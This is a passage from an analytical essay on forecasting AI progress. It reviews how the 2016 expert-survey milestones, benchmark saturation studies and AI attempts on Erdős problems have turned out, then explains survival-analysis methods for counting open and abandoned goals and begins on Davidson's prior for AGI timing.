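| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which ones to prove | 2059 | Disputed |

Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so most of the goals on the list looked fairly close. Grace and colleagues developed the questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers, and the choice of milestones reflects what the field was working on at the time. A quarter of the milestones are about games, only three require a robot body, and none requires a robot that can run a household.

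The blogger Scott Alexander graded the whole list in his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* and called the task hard and subjective. He marked 11 milestones as met in his first table but only nine in later tables, which leave out transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video. On the first count, the experts had done well, placing six milestones too early and six too late.

Respondents did much worse when Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. An AI program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series poker champion in 2019, yet they expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, met five more milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. Writing a goal down in advance keeps it on the list, but someone still has to check whether it has been met, and even specialists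 can overlook a success.

Alexander also found that the order in which the experts expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which it did. This makes it hard to correct for an easy or difficult list by asking experts how hard each goal looks.

The forecast dates also depend on how an analyst combines the individual answers. Grace and colleagues put the bestseller at 2049. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) give the 2016 forecast as 2059, probably because they combined the answers differently. The researchers they surveyed in 2019 expected the bestseller by 2034.

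### Where the 32 milestones stand now

Three milestones that Alexander marked as unmet in 2023 now seem to have been met. Current language models translate most kinds of text between major languages at least as well as a bilingual amateur. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human scored 90. This result came about 24 years earlier than forecast. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, compared with a human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds.

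Adding these to Alexander's first table gives 14 milestones met. Another 12 are disputed or untested, and 6 appear to be open.

| Median forecast in 2016 | Milestones | Met | Disputed or untested | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Later than that | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 32 | 14 | 12 | 6 |

For some disputed milestones, the evidence doesn't quite match the wording. In 2020 Google DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set, but the milestone covers every Atari game. In November 2025 a song credited to Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped a Billboard chart for country downloads, which takes far fewer sales than reaching the national Top 40. Other milestones are untested because nobody has had a reason to try them. One requires a system to translate a newly discovered language from a single document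 that also exists in English.

The mathematics milestone is the hardest to code. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who wrote that he would have recommended one AI-generated proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia system has produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. But the milestone requires AI to do such work routinely and to choose the theorems itself, and people still choose most of the problems.

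Some of the fourteen successes are also debatable. One milestone required a system that learns to sort long lists of numbers without being given the form of the solution, but today's language models were trained on many sorting programs.

The six open milestones are Angry Birds, StarCraft, Go with no more practice than a human player gets, laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and writing a bestseller. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft players in 2019, but the milestone requires beating the very best players at least half the time, which AlphaStar did not show it could do. Few researchers seem to have worked on StarCraft or Angry Birds recently, so some of the open milestones have probably been dropped in practice, and ten full years of exposure may be too many for those.

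If the experts' probabilities were right, researchers should have met at least ten of the first twenty milestones by mid-2026. They have met ten, or sixteen if all the disputed ones count. The 2016 forecasts have therefore been reasonably accurate for the milestones as a whole, despite large errors on individual ones.

The list also shows how much the unmet goals affect the estimate. With Alexander's dates, and 2024 as an approximate date for translation, the 14 successes came an average of 6.3 years after the survey. Adding ten years for each of the other 18 milestones brings the total waiting time to 268 years, or an estimated mean of 19 years per success. If the 12 disputed milestones count as met in 2026, the estimate falls to about 10 years. Researchers had posed some of the goals decades earlier, but these waits start in 2016, so they measure how quickly this set of goals has been met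 since the survey.

### Saturated benchmarks and solved benchmarks

A benchmark is also a goal that someone usually sets before any system has met it. However, researchers who study benchmarks tend to choose their list of goals afterwards, from the benchmarks that people have continued to use.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and finds that 29 are saturated, meaning they can no longer separate the best models. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable.

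Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE, and the researchers count a benchmark as saturated when S is at least 0.7.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model answers 90% correctly and the fifth-best 88%. The study calculates chance error from the square root of the number of questions, so that huge tests do not dominate the results, and therefore treats this benchmark as if it had 100 questions. The standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, R is 0.45 and S is 0.82, so the benchmark is saturated.

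If the top scores were 40% and 38% instead, S would be 0.92. The benchmark would count as even more saturated, although the best model would fail 60% of the questions. The definition's second condition does not rule this out in practice, because the study uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues warn that a cluster of low scores does not mean models have solved the task.

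The count of 29 also depends on the square root. With the full 10,000 questions in the first example, S would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using full question counts, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

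Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, at 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the two most consistent predictors in a statistical model that considered several factors together. Larger tests were less saturated. The rate for the newest benchmarks is perhaps more striking, since more than two-fifths of them already no longer separated the models.

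The sample leaves out many benchmarks that could change these figures. Akhtar and colleagues started with highly cited papers and 61 reports from major AI developers, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. They kept a benchmark from the developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five of them. They also required usable, reasonably current scores for several models, and later added benchmarks to fill gaps such as languages other than English. These rules suit a study of saturation, which needs enough scores to compare, but they exclude benchmarks that developers tried once and abandoned, whether because they were too hard, badly designed or already too easy. The exclusions could therefore bias the share in either direction.

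In November 2025 Deveci and Ataman used a simpler criterion, whether at least one model had scored 80% or more on a benchmark. This was true of 27 of the 52 benchmarks in their study. The two studies measure different things, although this proportion is close to 29 out of 60. Five models scoring between 38% and 40% can saturate a benchmark without any of them reaching 80%, and a benchmark where scores range from 70% to 95% meets the 80% criterion but still separates the models well.

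Age mattered much more under the 80% criterion. Of the 25 benchmarks below the threshold, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. Rapid progress probably explains much of this. But the sample contains only benchmarks that AI companies had chosen to report, and a company has little reason to keep reporting an old test on which its models do badly. Some old, unsolved benchmarks may be missing for the same reason that the dictation typewriter is missing from the Fifth Generation project's later accounts.

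### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Mathematicians have a better list, the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed well over a thousand, and since 2023 Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that records which are open. Anyone who tries the whole list knows both how many problems they attempted and how many they solved.

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team did this with Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks its own answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened to the 700 problems that the website then listed as open:

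| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

Fifty of the technically correct answers were useless because they solved a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. Nine of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these there and rediscovered the other four. Two of the four apparently new solutions settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

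The count of new solutions was once as high as nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts found earlier proofs. Most of the extra work went into these literature searches rather than into checking the mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which cites an earlier count of five new solutions and eight existing ones, explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

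Aletheia solved four of the 700 problems, or about 0.6%. That figure could be slightly too high, because someone may yet find an earlier proof, or too low, because the mathematicians did not examine the 488 answers that Aletheia's own checker had not passed. Either way, the success rate was very low, but an announcement that listed the four solved problems and omitted the other 696 would look impressive.

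Most groups omit their failures. Tao (2026), a mathematician who had set up a public wiki tracking AI work on the Erdős problems, warned in January that people had little incentive to report failed attempts and that successes were more likely to spread on social media. He pointed to a new database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records both. It suggested a true success rate of one or two per cent, with most successes on the easier problems. In August, he added in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) that published results often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help.

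This is survivorship bias applied to attempts instead of goals, because a record of announced solutions has no denominator.

The success rate per attempt also differs from the chance that someone will eventually solve a problem, because many people can try the same one. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, Bloom's website listed 483 solved problems. Quanta Magazine counted 565 in August, an increase of 82 in about six months. In the twenty months to August 2025, 111 problems had changed from open to solved. Some changes in both periods came from rediscovered proofs, and humans solved some of the problems, so the figures do not measure AI's contribution. But they show that a low success rate per attempt is compatible with fairly quick progress through the list.

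### How the choice of problems changes the result

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The team had used every problem statement that volunteers had translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that some of the nine were parts or variants of larger problems, and counts four whole problems that the system unambiguously resolved.

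Adamczewski and Bloom built a list that avoids this confusion. Bloom chose 65 problems for their mathematical interest and apparent difficulty, and they divided these into 68 conjectures. An AI system succeeds only if it proves or disproves the exact statement in Lean. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

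GPT-6 Astra then received more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000, and this raised the number of conjectures it had resolved to five. It made 172 further completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and resolved none of them. Because the paper reports these failures, readers can tell that the extra spending helped on only a few problems.

The low score could understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model might find a correct argument but be unable to express it in Lean. By the paper's own account, the choice of problems also depends heavily on Bloom's taste. Seven of them concern one of his favourite subjects, Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new idea could conceivably settle all seven.

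The date of the list creates a less obvious selection effect. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August 2026, so his list could not include famous ones that AI systems had already solved, such as the unit distance problem. The problems on the list are survivors of every earlier attempt, and this bias makes progress look slower. But the list is now fixed, so anyone who returns to it in 2036 will have a fair record of what happened to those 68 conjectures.

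A project called First Proof collects research problems that mathematicians have recently solved but never posted online. In its second round, four AI systems tried ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one answer for seven of them. First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős both fixed their problems in advance and published the failures, but the success rates were 70% and 3%, respectively.

Some of that gap comes from the rules, because First Proof accepts proofs in ordinary language and the 70% combines the best results of four systems. Most of it probably comes from differences between the problems. A mathematician had already found a short proof for every First Proof problem, while experts had failed for decades to solve many of Bloom's. A forecaster who wants a base rate for a new goal therefore has to judge which list the goal resembles more.

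## How can open and dropped goals be counted in a duration estimate?

Some of the durations on a forecaster's list will be unfinished, and a plain average cannot handle those. Medical statisticians often face the same problem, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. Their methods use how long each goal was under observation and whether researchers had met it by the end. In the invented list of ten goals, researchers met five, after 5, 12, 20, 39 and 58 years. Four are still open after 29, 43, 60 and 67 years, and researchers dropped one after 10 years.

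### Dividing by the exposure

The simplest estimate assumes a constant hazard rate. The met goals contribute 134 years of exposure, the open goals 199 and the dropped goal 10, for a total of 343. Five successes in 343 years is a rate of about 1.5% a year, and the mean is the inverse:

343 ÷ 5 = 68.6 years

The median wait is shorter than the mean, because a few very long waits pull up the mean. Under a constant hazard rate, the median is the mean times the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), or about 48 years. For a comparable goal posed in 2026, that gives a median date of 2074, compared with 2046 from the met goals alone.

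Five successes are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for the mean runs from 29 to 211 years, but even the low end is above the 26.8-year average for the met goals.

An analyst can check whether the rate is constant by splitting the exposure by the goals' age. During the goals' first 20 years there were three successes in 167 years of exposure, or 1.8% a year. After that there were two in 176 years, or 1.1% a year. With so few successes, the fall could easily be chance. A mixture of easy and hard goals would also produce it, since researchers meet the easy ones first. The Fifth Generation aims had the opposite pattern, so a method that allows the rate to change is useful.

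### Building the Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, makes no assumption about the shape of the survival function. The analyst goes through the list in order of duration and stops each time researchers met a goal. At each stop, n is the number of goals still unmet and under observation just beforehand, and d is the number met at that point. The estimated share still unmet after t years is the product of all the factors up to that time:

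S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

| Year | Goals under observation | Met | Factor | Share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.68 |
| 39 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.54 |
| 58 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.36 |

The number of goals under observation falls by two between years 5 and 12, because researchers met one goal in year 5 and dropped another in year 10. The dropped goal counts as unmet for the 10 years researchers pursued it and then leaves the calculation. The open goals also count as unmet until they leave the calculation, at 29, 43, 60 and 67 years.

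The median is the time at which the curve first falls to 0.5 or below. The curve stays at 0.54 from year 39 until year 58 and then drops to 0.36, so the median is 58 years. That is almost three times the 20 years from the met goals alone, and ten years longer than the median from the exposure method. The ten-year difference means little, because the curve can fall only when researchers meet a goal, and they met none between years 39 and 58.

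The curve is also very uncertain. By one common method, the 95% interval for the share still unmet after 58 years runs from 6% to 69%, and the interval for the median starts at 5 years and has no upper limit. Clark and colleagues note that the intervals are often wide at the end of such curves and that it can be sensible to stop plotting earlier.

### Why the curve stops above zero

The curve cannot reach zero here because the longest duration on the list, 67 years, belongs to an open goal. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) explains that a Kaplan–Meier curve levels off above zero whenever the longest observation is censored. The end of the curve can depend on a single goal. If researchers had met this one in year 67, when no other goal was still under observation, the curve would have dropped from 0.36 to zero.

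This leaves the mean undefined. The mean duration is the area under the survival function, and the curve gives only the area up to year 67, which is 43.9 years. The rest depends on what happens to the remaining 36%:

| Assumption about the goals unmet after 67 years | Overall mean (years) |
|---|---|
| Researchers meet them all immediately | 44 |
| Researchers meet 1.5% of them a year, the rate for the whole list | 69 |
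| Researchers meet 0.6% of them a year, the rate for mathematical conjectures | 105 |
| Nobody ever meets some of them | Infinite |

An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting the median, as medical studies usually do, or by reporting the 43.9 years as an average over a limited period. On average, a goal on this list spends about 44 of its first 67 years unmet.

### What to do with the dropped goal

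The calculation so far treated the dropped goal as censored at 10 years. This assumes that it had the same later prospects as the goals researchers kept pursuing, which would give it a 40% chance of still being unmet after 58 years.

It is easy to see how much this assumption matters. A Kaplan–Meier curve for the other nine goals puts the share unmet after 58 years at 35.6%. The dropped goal is a tenth of the list, so if D is the chance that it is still unmet, the share for all ten goals is

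0.9 × 0.356 + 0.1 × D

Setting D to 0.4 gives 0.36, the same as before. D is 1 if nobody ever meets the dropped goal, and 0 if someone met it a year after researchers dropped it.

| Treatment of the dropped goal | Unmet after 39 years | Unmet after 58 years | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored at 10 years | 0.54 | 0.36 | 58 |
| Never met | 0.58 | 0.42 | 58 |
| Met in year 11 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 39 |

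The median falls by 19 years in the last row only because the share unmet after 39 years drops just below half. The shares change by at most ten percentage points.

If researchers drop goals because they look hopeless, the censoring is informative, and the Kaplan–Meier curve makes goals look easier than they are. In *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, Slud and Rubinstein (1983) calculated this error for a hypothetical study of five equally common groups of patients, with death rates in the proportions 1 to 5, in which about two-thirds of all patients left early. When the patients with the lowest death rates left fastest, the Kaplan–Meier curve put the surviving share at 9% when the true share was 20%. If a death stands for a met goal, this corresponds to a list where researchers quickly give up on the hardest goals.

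When the patients with the highest death rates left fastest, the curve gave 31% instead of 20%. This can also happen with AI goals, because a public sponsor may leave a problem to companies that are close to solving it. Private research was one reason for the cuts to the Fifth Generation project. An analyst who knows only that sponsors dropped a goal can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

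Leaving out dropped goals is worse in principle. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* considers the same exclusion for patients who die before they can go home. Excluding them means using a future event to decide who counts today, since nobody knows on a patient's first day that the patient will die on the tenth. Similarly, nobody could have removed the dropped goal from the list in year 5, because nobody knew then that its researchers would give up in year 10.

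### Two different questions about dropped goals

Death and discharge are competing risks for a hospital patient, meaning that only one of them can end a given stay. Meeting a goal and dropping it compete in the same way within a single research programme.

With competing risks, an analyst must choose between two quantities to estimate. The first is how long goals would take if nobody dropped them. The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates this if dropping is unrelated to a goal's prospects, and it gives 64% met within 58 years. The second is the share of goals that programmes actually meet, called the cumulative incidence. It counts the dropped goal as never met, and is 58% for the ten goals.

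Clark, Bradburn and colleagues warn in *Survival Analysis Part IV* (2003) that using Kaplan–Meier instead of the cumulative incidence tends to overstate how many cases reach each outcome. A ministry planning a research programme should therefore use the cumulative incidence, because its own programme may also drop goals.

A forecaster who wants to know when anyone will meet a goal can keep following it after its sponsor drops it. Doing so removed all the censoring from the Fifth Generation sample. Clark and colleagues consider good follow-up by far the best solution for patients too. Goals such as a dictation machine are easier to follow than patients, who may be impossible to trace after they leave a trial, because anyone can check whether the machine exists.

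### Why more data cannot settle the matter

An analyst who can't follow the dropped goals can't tell from durations and outcomes alone whether dropping was related to difficulty, as *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves.

Each goal has two possible dates, which are when researchers would meet it if they never gave up and when they would give up if they never met it. The analyst sees only the earlier one. Tsiatis showed that any pattern of observed dates exactly fits some model in which the two dates are unrelated. Infinitely many models in which they are related fit it equally well. A good fit is therefore no evidence that dropping a goal was unrelated to its difficulty, however many goals of the same kind the analyst adds.

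Tsiatis also gave an example with two causes of death. In one version, 37% of animals would survive for ten units of time if they faced only the first cause. An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would calculate 14% and could not detect the mistake from the data.

Additional information about each case can help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, under certain conditions, Tsiatis's result no longer holds when researchers have data on the characteristics of the cases, though only for models of a particular form. Weighting the cases is a more common remedy. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes patients who move to another hospital because their treatment is not working well. If researchers can predict who leaves, they can give more weight to similar patients who stay.

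If sponsors dropped half of the robotics goals and none of the others, an analyst could count each remaining robotics goal twice. This works only if the dropped goals were about as hard as the ones that continued. If sponsors dropped the hardest ones, the weighted estimate would still be too optimistic.

### Using bounds

Since the record cannot show which treatment is right, an analyst can report the results of the extreme assumptions. For the ten goals, the share still unmet after 58 years is between 32% and 42%, depending on what happened to the dropped goal. The open goals need no such range, because only the date of the study cut them short. (If recently posed goals are much easier or harder than old ones, even this censoring is slightly informative, but Slud and Rubinstein found noticeable bias only when a strong trend was combined with heavy censoring.)

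The distance between these bounds equals the share of goals already dropped by that time. If one goal in ten has been dropped, the range is ten percentage points wide. If the analyst stops following the Fifth Generation aims when the project ended, six of the seven count as dropped, and the eventual range of 86 points is too wide to be useful.

Slud and Rubinstein offer narrower bounds. Their method divides the hazard rate of a case after it leaves the study by the hazard rate of comparable cases that remain. A ratio of 0 means a dropped goal is never met, and an infinite ratio means it is met at once. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier curve. The analyst chooses a plausible range, such as one-half to two, and calculates the curve at each end.

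They tried this on 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blocked arteries in the lung, treating heart attacks as the event and the other two causes as censoring. Under the extreme assumptions, the share without a fatal heart attack after 51 months was between 17% and 43%. With ratios from one-half to two, it was between 26% and 36%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 31%.

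Applying the same ratios to the dropped AI goal gives an estimate of 34% to 38% of goals still unmet after 58 years. The median is 58 years across that range, and it falls to 39 years only if the dropped goal became almost four times as likely to be met each year as the goals researchers kept pursuing.

The Fifth Generation aims show that a ratio above 1 is possible even for goals that researchers had abandoned. While the project was funding the aims, it met one in 56 years of exposure, or 1.8% a year. After it stopped, other researchers met the remaining six in 138 years of exposure, or 4.3% a year, which is 2.4 times the earlier rate. The comparison is crude because researchers in later decades had better methods and faster computers than those in the 1980s. Still, it suggests that assuming the worst about every dropped goal would be too pessimistic.

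### Slow goals and goals that nobody will meet

All the estimates with a constant hazard rate assume that researchers will eventually meet every goal. Cure models, which statisticians have used since the 1940s, drop that assumption. The name comes from patients who are cured of a disease and so never relapse. If c is the share of goals that nobody will ever meet and S_u(t) is the survival function for the rest, then

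S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t)

The next table shows this model fitted to the ten goals for three assumed values of c, with a constant hazard rate for the other goals. The last column gives the probability of the ten outcomes under each value of c, relative to the first row.

| Share never met | Yearly rate for the rest | Median (years) | Unmet after 67 years | Unmet after 200 years | Relative probability of the data |
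|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 48 | 38% | 5% | 1 |
| 25% | 2.1% | 52 | 43% | 26% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 2.9% | None | 57% | 50% | 0.40 |

The data barely distinguish the first two rows. If a quarter of the goals are hopeless, the remaining ones must be easier, and over the first 67 years the two effects nearly cancel out, but after 200 years the forecasts differ by a factor of five. Even if half the goals are hopeless, the observed outcomes are 40% as probable as they would be if none were, so the evidence is far too weak to reject that model.

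Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that slow cases can be separated from cured ones only if observation lasts longer than the slowest case takes to have the event. Otherwise, cases censored late could belong to either group. AI research is about 70 years old, so no list of AI goals can meet this condition if some achievable goals take a century.

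One check on whether follow-up was long enough divides the estimated share of achievable goals still unmet at the end of observation by the share of all goals still unmet. Follow-up counts as long enough only if the result is below 0.05. In the model where 25% of the ten goals are hopeless, the result is 0.56, so follow-up was too short by this check.

A flat stretch at the end of a Kaplan–Meier curve is not enough to show that the remaining goals will never be met. The curve for the ten goals is flat at 0.36 from year 58 to year 67, but only two goals were still under observation by then, and nine years without a success is unremarkable. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging a plateau by eye can overestimate the share of "cured" cases, which here are goals that will never be met. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating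 sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that the end of the curve can still be above its eventual level if follow-up is too short. Some of the goals behind the 0.36 may therefore still be met, but slowly.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a review of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date. The early cure models sometimes gave quite different estimates of average survival from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted the direction of the change.

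For this reason they recommend first asking whether there is an independent reason to expect cures. Doctors have one for acute myeloid leukaemia, because they typically regard patients who survive for five years as cured. For most AI goals there is reason to expect the opposite, because people can do housework and use common sense, so some physical system can clearly do these things. A goal could still go unmet forever because nobody wants it any more, which may be happening to some of the video-game milestones from the 2016 expert survey. An analyst who uses a cure model for AI goals should therefore choose the "never" share by argument and show several values, since it cannot be estimated from a list of this length.

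### Mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method to study mathematical conjectures and found a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year. Its researchers took a list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, and in 2020 they marked the ones whose status had changed. According to Bergal, an exponential function with a half-life of 117 years fits the curve closely, which implies a mean of 169 years.

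Unlike the curve for the ten goals, this one falls to zero, at 750 years. The researchers left that point out of the fit because their spreadsheet function could not take the logarithm of zero. This probably did little harm, since the fitted function gives about 1% unresolved after 750 years. Bergal warns that the last hundred years of the curve are based on few conjectures and could easily be inaccurate.

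The more serious biases concern which conjectures people remember. Besides the two opposite effects of fame on old and hard conjectures, Bergal suggests that people are more likely to remember very recent solutions. This would affect the estimate only because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has probably changed. Bergal therefore describes the result as conditional on a conjecture being remembered as notable. This condition is restrictive because most questions mathematicians ask never get a Wikipedia page.

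*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), an earlier study of a similar list, reached a different figure. It used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them resolved. Its best model had a hazard rate of 1% a year, equivalent to a half-life of 69 years. Hisano and Sornette allowed for growth in the number of new conjectures, which had tripled about every 55 years, but they were doubtful about the whole exercise. Three other families of curves fitted almost as well. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures resolved within a few years or decades, which would make the typical wait look too long.

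Hisano and Sornette were responding to a real case of survivorship bias. In December 2010, New Scientist magazine used 18 solved problems to forecast when someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The magazine put the chance of an answer by 2024 at roughly 50%. A reader soon objected that the method included only solved problems.

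Including the open conjectures lowered the forecast only to 41%, which is still too high because it counts years that had already passed. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the P versus NP question precisely, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without an answer, and the same rate gives a chance of about 11% over the remaining 12. The years a goal has already been open belong in the estimate of the hazard rate, but a forecast for that goal has to start from the present. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that P versus NP was still publicly unsolved in late November 2026.

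They also report that on 20 November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was made with the help of the company's Claude model. An analyst in 2020 would have had to censor the conjecture at 161 years, but it is now resolved, with a duration of 167 years.

An analyst could also use the two dates of the AI Impacts list to get a cleaner estimate, by taking only the conjectures that were open in 2014, counting how many were resolved by 2020, and dividing that count by the total years the conjectures spent open in that period. None of these conjectures could owe their fame to a solution that came before the list. But six years is short, so few would have been resolved.

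Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up a test of this kind with a list of 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022. Sempere used only each conjecture's age to calculate its chance of being resolved, and published 90% ranges for how many mathematicians would resolve. The last column below applies the AI Impacts rate to 206 conjectures.

| Period from November 2022 | Sempere's 90% range | Expected at 0.6% a year |
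|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 6 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 12 |

The forecasts differ enough for the results to support one over the other, although a surge of AI-assisted proofs could make both too low.

### What a list of AI goals should record

Most lists of AI milestones give only a name and a year, which is not enough for any of these methods. The next table shows what an analyst would need, using the dictation goal of the Fifth Generation project as an example.

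| Information | Entry for dictation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target and source | Typewriter with a 10,000-word vocabulary, from the 1981 plan | Judging whether anyone has met it |
| Date posed | October 1981 | Start of the exposure |
| Date added to the list | After someone had met it | Detecting selection by outcome |
| Sponsor's departure and reasons | Funding cut in 1984 because of the budget and private research; project closed in 1993 | Judging whether censoring is informative |
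| Other groups at work | IBM throughout the 1980s | Deciding whether exposure continued |
| Earliest and latest date met | About 1987 with pauses between words, 1997 without | Interval censoring |

Whether a goal counts as met can depend on its exact wording, even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about "density", a word with several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. The website now marks the problem as solved. AI goals are usually much vaguer, so the entry for each one should say which version of the goal each date refers to.

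The record for each open goal should also include the date when someone last checked whether it had been met. The Erdős problems website listed 685 problems as open at the end of October 2025. In their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that solutions are scattered across the literature, so it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is open or was solved decades ago. If nobody has checked a goal since 2019, the analyst should censor it in 2019 instead of assuming seven more years without success.

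*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, shows how to maintain such a list. Each problem has a permanent identifier, a source and a status. When a review found that four problems had been resolved in 2026, the maintainers moved them to a separate set of solved problems and did not reuse their identifiers. They removed another because its answer was already in the literature, and rejected candidates that overlapped with problems already on the list.

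A duration estimate has to treat these changes differently. A problem solved in 2026 should stay in the data as a success, and all the time it was open before then should still count. One solved before the list began should come out, since it was never open during the period of observation. Overlapping goals should count once, as should the repeated promises of a household robot.

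## How should unmet goals enter a prior for AGI?

AGI is itself an unmet goal, which researchers have pursued since the Dartmouth conference in 1956. To estimate when they will meet it, a forecaster can start from a prior, the probability they give an event before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson built such a prior in 2021. He based one input on technologies that had succeeded, then divided it by 3 to allow for the failures he had left out.

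### How Davidson's framework works

Davidson asks what someone could reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether anyone had built AGI. This person knows nothing about chess programs or chatbots.

He starts from a question the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked about the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance was equally likely. After n failures and no successes, his rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year of AI research is a trial, the 64 failures up to the end of 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

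But the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The trial is the unit of effort, such as one calendar year of research.
- The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mainly uses 1956.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of building AGI in the first trial, as judged before any failures.
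- The number of virtual successes controls how slowly the forecaster abandons that first judgement.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1/(X + n/v)

For example, a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and sees 100 years of failure ends at 1/1100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one and 1/110 with ten. With 0.1 virtual successes, the chance is already down to 1/600 after 50 years. Davidson thinks that drop is much too large, because 50 years of failure are not very surprising if the yearly chance is 1%. He thinks the drop with ten virtual successes is much too small, because a century of failure at that yearly chance is somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 37%. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

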